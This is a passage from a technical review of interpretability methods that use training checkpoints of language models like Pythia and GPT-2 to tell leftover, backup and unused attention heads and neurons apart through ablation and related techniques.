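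To test for redundancy, the researcher also measures what ablating the candidate adds once $R$, the other components that might do the same job, is gone, as Gong and colleagues did in finished models:

$$E_t(c \mid R) = E_t(R \cup \{c\}) - E_t(R).$$

Repeating this at each checkpoint can show when a component became a backup and whether it later stopped being one.

Finally, the researcher needs to decide in advance how small an effect counts as none. In a side experiment, Dahiya and Blondin set a limit of 0.02 on the difference between two interventions. All seven estimates fell within the limit, but several uncertainty intervals extended beyond it, so they concluded that the difference was small, not that it was zero. To identify a component as a leftover, the whole interval should lie within the chosen limit, not just the estimate.

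### Five patterns

| Structural score | Ablation effect | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls to the control level, alone and in the set | Candidate leftover |
| Rises first | Rises later | Not yet used at the early checkpoints |
| Falls | Falls | Erased |
| High for some or all of training | Never above the control level, alone or in the set | Never used |
| Stays high | Falls when ablated alone, but not in the set | Redundant |

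A researcher can recognise the "not yet used" pattern only in hindsight, because until the effect appears, the component looks exactly like one that the network will never use. "Erased" should refer only to the function that was lost, since the component may have taken on another.

The heads that Dahiya and Blondin studied were harmful at first, whereas the table assumes that a working component helps. Early in training, Pythia models go through a period of preferring the repeated, wrong name in the name task. In Pythia 160M, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, where guessing between the two names would give 50%, and then recovered. The researchers selected 21 of the model's 144 heads at that checkpoint and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This improved the logit difference by 0.80, so the heads had been doing harm. The same replacement had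 a much smaller effect at later checkpoints, and it didn't always improve the result. With a different replacement, the same 21 heads were helpful late in training.

A component that changes from harmful to helpful must at some point have an effect of about zero. If a checkpoint falls near that point, the component will look idle when it is changing roles. Researchers should therefore plot the sign of the effect as well as its size, and not call a component a leftover based on one null result.

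### Neurons that detect German

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed German-detecting neurons through the training of Pythia 70M. To measure structure, they collected 10,000 activations of each neuron on German text and 10,000 on English text. They found the threshold that best separated the two languages, tested it on held-out activations, and scored the result with F1, which penalises both missed German and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

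They measured a neuron's effect by fixing its activation at its average on English text, a form of mean ablation, and recording how much the loss on German text rose.

At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most reached that score around checkpoint 10, when the model was acquiring most of its general ability in both languages, and most had stopped detecting German by about checkpoint 15. (If the paper counts Pythia's 154 checkpoints from zero, these are steps 512 and 5,000 out of 143,000.) Ablating most of the 229 neurons had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. These neurons appear never to have mattered, and they later lost the ability to detect German, so they are not leftovers.

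It is less certain that these neurons never mattered than that they stopped detecting German. Quirke and colleagues report ablation effects at every tenth checkpoint, so there may be only one measurement from the short period when most of these neurons were good detectors. They also report the effects of ablating neurons one at a time. With so many detectors present at once, the model could have used the German signal without depending on any single neuron. Ablating all of them together around checkpoint 10 would show whether they were unused or redundant.

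Neuron 669 in layer 3 (L3N669), by contrast, became an accurate German detector before ablating it had much effect. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by over 10% at checkpoint 100. A researcher who had only the model from checkpoint 20 would have found an excellent German detector with almost no effect on the loss, and could have mistaken it for a leftover. The later checkpoints show that the model had not yet come to depend on the neuron, rather than having stopped depending on it.

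Much of the increase came from other neurons that began to depend on L3N669. Quirke and colleagues looked at 189 common German three-token sequences (trigrams). The model learned to predict nearly all of them around checkpoint 10, and before checkpoint 30 it predicted them almost as well without L3N669. By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. The researchers had picked trigrams that depend strongly on the neuron, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to German in general.

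The model's predictions of the trigrams hardly improved while this dependence grew. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection instead helps by preventing the neurons that complete German trigrams from activating on other text. The ablation effect rose mostly after the neuron had become a good detector. A component's effect depends on what later layers do with its output, so the effect can rise or fall while the component stays the same. A component could therefore become vestigial without any change to its own weights if later layers stopped using its output.

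### One head takes over from another

The study closest to the full protocol is *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), which tested Pythia models on words with more than one meaning. Rivière and Trott gave the models pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word, then calculated how much of the variation in human ratings of relatedness these distances explained ($R^2$). The smallest model, Pythia-14M, ended training with an $R^2$ of only 0.15 and had reached most of that by step 2,000.

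The structural score measured how much a head attended from the noun to the word that settles its meaning, here "marinated" or "friendly". Heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 stood out because their attention to this word rose at about the same time as the model's performance. At each of the 154 checkpoints, Rivière and Trott ablated these heads separately and together, and did the same with two control heads from the same layer.

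They ablated a head by setting its query and key matrices to zero. Its attention then no longer depends on the words, but the head still copies information from the positions it attends to. This ablation suits the structural score because it removes the property the score measures and leaves the rest of the head in place.

Ablating head 1 did more damage early in training, and ablating head 2 did more later. Ablating both heads together hurt performance more consistently throughout training. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton".

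Head 1 may not be a leftover. Rivière and Trott note that the timing of the two heads' effects matches the timing of their attention. If head 1's attention to the modifier faded along with its effect, training erased the head's role in this task rather than leaving it behind.

The two heads also respond differently when the modifier is further from the noun. In phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun. Rivière and Trott had no human ratings for these phrases, so they ran the ablations only on sentences where the modifier comes directly before the noun. Head 1 may have become unnecessary in those sentences but remained useful in others.

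The results for the larger Pythia-410M are harder to interpret. Rivière and Trott chose six heads that attended to the modifier in many kinds of sentence, but ablating them had about one-thirtieth of the effect seen in the smaller model. In the final layers, the damage was distinguishable from that of ablating control heads only at step 1,000. A leftover would produce an early effect that later disappears, but Rivière and Trott suggest that, because the model has 384 heads, their functions overlap or the information came to travel by other routes. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to find the other routes and block them too.

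### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher studies head A, an induction head, and suspects that heads B and C now do its job. Each effect is the increase in loss, in nats, that mean ablation causes on text with repeated phrases.

| Measurement | Step 2,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 140,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's attention to the right token | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Loss increase without A | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
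| Loss increase without B and C | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Loss increase without A, B and C | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| What removing A adds once B and C are gone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

At each checkpoint, 95% of the control heads from A's layer have effects between −0.02 and 0.03, both in the intact network and after B and C are removed.

At step 2,000, A does most of the copying. At step 20,000, the harm from removing A is 0.12 when B and C are intact but 0.25 when they have already been removed, so B and C already compensate for part of A's removal. By step 140,000, removing A has no effect beyond the control level, whether or not B and C are removed first, though A's attention pattern has hardly changed. Head A now meets all three conditions for a vestigial component, at least for copying repeated phrases.

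The bottom row shows whether A is a leftover or a backup. If removing all three heads at step 140,000 had raised the loss by 0.80, removing A along with the other two would have added 0.35, and A would be a backup, even though the results for A alone would have been the same.

The researcher should also ask how A's attention pattern could have survived. Suppose the average learning rate was 0.0003 and the AdamW weight decay was 0.01. A head that had been idle since step 20,000 would still have about 70% of each weight and 49% of the query-key product that sets its attention, so a recognisable pattern could remain. With a decay of 0.1, less than 0.1% of that product would be left. A surviving pattern would then suggest that A was useful on other text, and the researcher would need to test it on code, other languages and unrelated tasks before calling it vestigial in general.

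### What can distort the curves

When checkpoints are widely spaced, a component can become useful and then useless between two of them. Its effect would then be zero at every measurement, and it would look as if the network had never used it. Large changes can happen within one such gap. In Pythia 160M, the head that later does most to suppress the repeated name gave it 0.9% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, with no public checkpoint in between. To see the order of events more closely, Dahiya and Blondin used a copy they had trained separately and saved every 50 steps around the transition. In that copy, the heads that promote the wrong name did measurable harm from step 1,800, and a set of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

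The intact network's loss also changes. On a fixed sample of text, the loss of Pythia 160M fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. An ablation that added 0.10 to the loss at both checkpoints would raise it by 2.7% at the first and 3.7% at the second, so the effect would appear to grow by more than a third. This change is far too small to explain the 25-fold rise for L3N669, but it could explain a smaller trend.

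Accuracy has the same problem. In Xu's codeword model, removing the four important heads lowered accuracy more at step 10,000 than at step 4,000, but only because the intact model had improved. Reporting the intact, ablated and control scores at each checkpoint avoids this confusion.

Early rankings can also pick out the wrong heads. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads with the largest measured effects at early checkpoints behaved like attention sinks. Checking whether a head already attended most to the first token missed some that were still turning into sinks, so the study excluded any head whose attention to the first token increased at every position between the earlier and later checkpoints. Without a filter like this, a researcher could mistake heads that are turning into sinks for a working circuit in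 decline.

A head's function can change during further training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili trained GPT-2 small further on the name task, and head 10 in layer 10 changed from a backup into a name mover within three passes through the data. Its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. A single structural score won't show a change to a function that it doesn't measure. Xu's procedure is more informative because it scores every head for six common attention patterns, including attention to the previous token, the first token and an earlier copy of the current token.

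Some methods for tracking circuits would also discard leftovers. For the name task, Tigges and colleagues kept a head only if it passed a test of its function and ablating it lowered performance. This rule is reasonable for finding the heads that contribute to the task at each checkpoint. But a leftover passes the first test and fails the second, so a search for leftovers has to keep heads that this rule excludes.

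Self-repair can grow during training, which reduces the total effect of ablating a component and can make it look as though the component has stopped contributing when it is doing as much as before. Recording the component's direct effect at each checkpoint would reveal this, but it can't replace the joint ablation, because some heads work only through later ones.

Testing every head at every checkpoint is feasible for a small model, but it produces many false positives. Huang's analysis of GPT-2 small took just over three minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. At that rate, a researcher could cover 154 checkpoints of a similar model in about eight and a half hours. But 144 heads at 154 checkpoints give 22,176 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 1,100 of them would look significant by chance even if no head had any effect. An early effect that appears at only one checkpoint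 is therefore weak evidence that a component once contributed. The effect should persist over several neighbouring checkpoints or reappear on new examples.

Even strong evidence that a head is a leftover applies only to the training run it came from. Xu trained the codeword model six times from different random starts, and each run used a different set of heads. One run relied on heads in the first layer, while the heads identified in the other five were all in the last three layers. When Rivière and Trott repeated their attention measurements on nine more runs of Pythia-14M, attention to the modifier always rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. They did not repeat the ablations, so nobody knows whether one head also takes over from another in those runs. A useful replication would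 look for the same sequence of events in any head, since there is no reason to expect it in the same one.

This variation also limits what researchers can do with models whose developers release only the final weights. Researchers can train a similar model and save its checkpoints, as Dahiya and Blondin did with their second Pythia 160M. Those checkpoints could show that leftovers of a certain kind occur in such models, but the new model's heads won't correspond one to one with the original's. Researchers could show that a particular head in the original model has no detectable function now, but they could not measure whether it ever had one.

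## What can training history add to tests on the finished network?

Repeating an ablation at each checkpoint shows how much a part matters at that stage of training, but the researcher has to choose the parts in advance. Of three other methods that use checkpoints, one finds features and follows them through training, another measures how precisely an attention head's weights have to be set, and the third moves parts of a network from one checkpoint to another. No published study seems to have used any of these three to identify a vestigial component. They are most promising for deciding which parts to test and which other parts to remove at the same time.

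### Following features instead of neurons

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a pattern that one neuron detects early in training may later depend on others. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid this problem with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many checkpoints using one shared list of features. They ran the same text through 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation vector of checkpoint $\theta$ at token $x$, the crosscoder computes

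$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{enc}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{dec}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{dec}.$$

The first equation combines all the checkpoints into one set of feature strengths, and $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. It also penalises active features, more heavily if their decoder vectors are long. If a feature is absent from a checkpoint, this penalty shrinks its decoder vector there almost to zero. The vector's length (the decoder norm) therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

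To check this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from each checkpoint's activations. The classifiers made larger errors where the decoder norm was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.867.

In Pythia-160M, most features began to form around step 1,000, and most of these were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. Since a feature can be present without being useful, Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each one helped the model predict the right verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". During training, the largest contributor shifted among three features that mark phrases like "near the desk" or the ends of such phrases.

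A leftover feature's decoder norm would stay high while its contribution fell to zero, and the contribution would remain zero even if researchers removed the features that replaced it. Ge and colleagues measured both quantities but did not look for this combination. The method would suit properties like class selectivity, because a researcher can subtract one feature from the activations without removing the neurons' other signals.

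The main weakness is that the features depend on how the crosscoder fits the data. The crosscoder occasionally splits one feature into several similar ones, so an apparent handover could be a single feature listed twice. The estimate of a feature's contribution also relies on gradients, which can be zero for a backup.

### Measuring how precisely a head's weights are set

Ablation replaces a head's output. The refined local learning coefficient instead measures how much the loss rises when a head's weights change slightly. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it as

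$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big),$$

where $w^*$ is the checkpoint's weights and $\ell$ is the loss. The average is over nearby weights $w$, which the researchers sample with small noisy training steps that change only the head in question. The number of text samples is $n$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

The quantity behind this estimate has a geometric definition. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$. Then

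$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

If the loss rises with the square of the change in a single weight, halving $t$ shrinks the weight's allowed range by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the weight doesn't affect the loss, the range doesn't shrink and $\lambda = 0$. A head whose output the rest of the network doesn't use should therefore score about zero, even if its weights are large or its attention pattern is striking.

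The researchers applied the method to a two-layer language model with 16 heads and no MLPs. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged, and groups based on the curves' shapes matched the heads' functions. The method can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of text. Two induction heads had nearly the same score on general text, but one scored much higher on code. Ablation then confirmed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

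The most useful result for finding leftovers came from scoring the heads on simple patterns that a one-layer model can learn. Several first-layer heads lost much of this score during training, although, judging by ablation, they had kept the same general function. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that these heads had started to support heads in the second layer. When they blocked only what the first-layer heads passed to a bracket-matching head, the loss on nested brackets rose, starting at about the point in training they had expected from the scores.

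They also found that one head took over another's task, which could have left the first head vestigial. At step 8,500, head 0 in the first layer helped predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By step 50,000, a head in the second layer did this instead, and the first head helped with "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago". The evidence comes from ablating each head and examining the 1,000 tokens it affected most across 100,000 text samples. The first head could still contribute slightly to predicting "ago" in "years ago", or act as a backup. The paper doesn't report ablating both heads together, which would test this.

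The estimate assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of the scores more than their exact values. At the end of training, that order was very close to the one from resample ablation, so the estimate may add little if the goal is only to find idle heads. A backup head could also score low, because small changes to it do little harm while the main head is working.

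However, the method could help distinguish a dormant head from a disconnected one. Removing either might not change the loss on the test text, but a small change to a dormant head's weights could make it active at the wrong time and raise the loss. The same change to a disconnected head would have no effect. This prediction follows from the definition, and the paper does not test it.

### Moving parts between checkpoints

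The layer swaps in the character network showed which part of it had changed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* applies the same idea to individual heads in Pythia models, but moves only their attention patterns. If $S$ is a head's attention pattern and $V$ is the information available to copy, the head's output before its final matrix is $SV$. The procedure has four steps:

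1. Find the first checkpoint at which the model completes a prompt correctly, and the checkpoint before it.
2. Record a head's attention pattern $S'$ on that prompt at the later checkpoint.
3. Run the earlier checkpoint with $S'V$ in place of $SV$, and measure the rise in the right answer's probability.
4. Repeat for every head, then transfer the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together.

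Transferring these patterns recovered most of the improvement. For these prompts, the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

The important heads varied from prompt to prompt, even within one task. For copying in Pythia-410M, two prompts shared an average of 22.9% of the heads selected for either prompt, compared with 4.8% expected by chance. Across seven training runs, the figure ranged from 6.7% to 45.5%. A head that looks idle on one copying prompt may therefore matter on another.

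The experiment is limited for finding leftovers mainly because it moves later patterns into an earlier model, which shows what the earlier model lacked rather than what the finished model has stopped using. The reverse experiment would put an old version of a head into the finished network. Suppose a head copied text at step 2,000 but now has no effect. A researcher could remove the current copying heads and restore the step-2,000 version of this head. If copying returned, the later layers could still use such a head, so the head itself must have changed. If copying didn't return, the later layers might have stopped using the head's output.

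A failed transfer would be hard to interpret, though, because the old head might fail only because its output points in directions that the finished network no longer uses. Ge and colleagues found that before step 1,000, most features had directions nearly at right angles to their later ones, and that the directions kept rotating slowly afterwards. A useful control would be to transfer an old version of a head that works at both checkpoints. If that also failed, the first failure would be weak evidence about the candidate.

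*Weight Patching* (2026) replaces a head's query and output matrices in a base model with those from a fine-tuned copy, to test whether that head alone can reproduce a behaviour the copy learned. It keeps the base model's key and value matrices because several heads share them in many models. The same replacement could work between pre-training checkpoints.

A head can look specialised without ever having had a function. Şahin and colleagues showed this by feeding the output of layer 4 at step 5,000 into the same model with its random starting weights. Some later heads then attended as induction heads do, although they were still untrained. These heads were also among the five with the strongest induction patterns in the finished model, so part of a head's structural score can come from its random starting weights. A researcher who suspects that an idle induction head is a leftover could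 run this test before assuming that it was once useful.

### Can the past matter if the weights fix the behaviour?

The main objection to using training history is that a network's output depends only on its input and its present weights. Let $C$ be a claim about what the network computes now, $w_T$ its final weights and $h$ its training history. Then

$$P(C \mid w_T, h) = P(C \mid w_T).$$

Someone who completely understood a network's weights would learn nothing more about its present function from its training history. If a thorough test shows that a head does nothing now, evidence that it was once useful can't change that result. History is necessary only to show that a part contributed earlier in training.

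In practice, a researcher has the weights but doesn't know everything that follows from them. The researcher knows the network's function only through a set of test results $D$. When those tests are incomplete, $P(C \mid D, h)$ can differ from $P(C \mid D)$, so the training history $h$ can be evidence about the finished network.

Tests on the finished network are nearly always incomplete. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can detect the known backup heads by removing three particular heads. Someone who suspected that a head was a backup, but didn't know which three heads it backed up, would have 477,191 possible trios to test. If training checkpoints showed three heads gaining influence as the suspected backup lost it, those three would be the obvious ones to test first.

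*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* uses training checkpoints to identify early induction heads that later lost their pattern. A search for induction heads in the finished models would have missed them. Ablating these heads in groups showed that those that had become attention sinks no longer mattered for induction. Those that had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token still did, because finding the earlier copy is one step of induction. Neither group consists of leftovers, since both lost the original pattern, but the example shows how checkpoints can identify which heads to test by ablation.

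To find leftover heads, a researcher has to start with heads that worked early in training and follow them forward. Dahiya and Blondin instead chose a head that suppresses the repeated name in finished Pythia models and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. This can date when a working head began its function, but it can't find leftovers because it starts with heads that work at the end of training.

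In Pythia-410M, the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name fell from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at the end of training. Over the same period, its measured push against that name strengthened from −0.246 to −2.105. Someone tracking only its attention might have concluded that the head was falling out of use.

A part's earlier function can also suggest which inputs to test. If a head once handled dates, for example, a researcher should try unusual dates before concluding that it is idle.

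Training history can also help explain why a network turned out as it did. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well language models' word probabilities predict human reading times. The match improves early in training, then stops improving or gets worse at about the time specialised heads appear. If those heads caused the decline directly, removing them should restore the match. When heads were ablated one at a time, removing those with strong induction patterns improved the match in one small Pythia model on one set of reading data, but other models and data often showed no such relationship or the opposite one.

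Discouraging specialised heads from forming during training reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that forming these heads changes what the model learns afterwards. Their evidence is not decisive, since they ablated heads one at a time and the training penalty may have affected more than the heads. If they are right, the early heads could have a lasting influence that later ablation can't undo. This is consistent with the objection, because that influence would be stored in the weights of the whole network.

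### When thousands of explanations pass the same tests

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can remain undecided even in a tiny network. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and its two hidden layers of three neurons each were small enough to search exhaustively for possible circuits.

A search for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, found 85. Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

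They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the steps. To test a match, they replaced neurons' values with the values they took on another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each formula.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger but also perform many more tasks, so these results don't predict how many interpretations would fit a language model.

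Training history could help choose between some of these circuits. A circuit that passes the first test can compute XOR alone, but the full network may not rely on it. If circuit P passes from the moment the network solves the task, and circuit Q passes only much later, P is the better candidate for the original mechanism. If removing the parts found only in P no longer has any effect, P may be a leftover or a backup, and the obvious next test is to remove P and Q together. Méloux and colleagues varied how long they trained their networks but did not follow individual circuits through training.

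History can't decide between two descriptions of the same neuron when both fit its behaviour. Suppose a neuron has these values:

| Inputs | Earlier checkpoint | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In the finished network, a cut-off of 0.5 makes the neuron an OR gate, and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. At the earlier checkpoint, random noise in the inputs might hide the difference between outputs of 1.0 and 1.1, so that only the OR description fits. The checkpoints would then show that OR fitted first, but not that it is the correct description now. The next layer receives the neuron's numerical output and may use the gaps around both cut-offs.

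Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They suggest that an explanation may only need to predict a network's behaviour and help people control it. By that standard, both descriptions of the neuron could be acceptable, whichever one fitted first.
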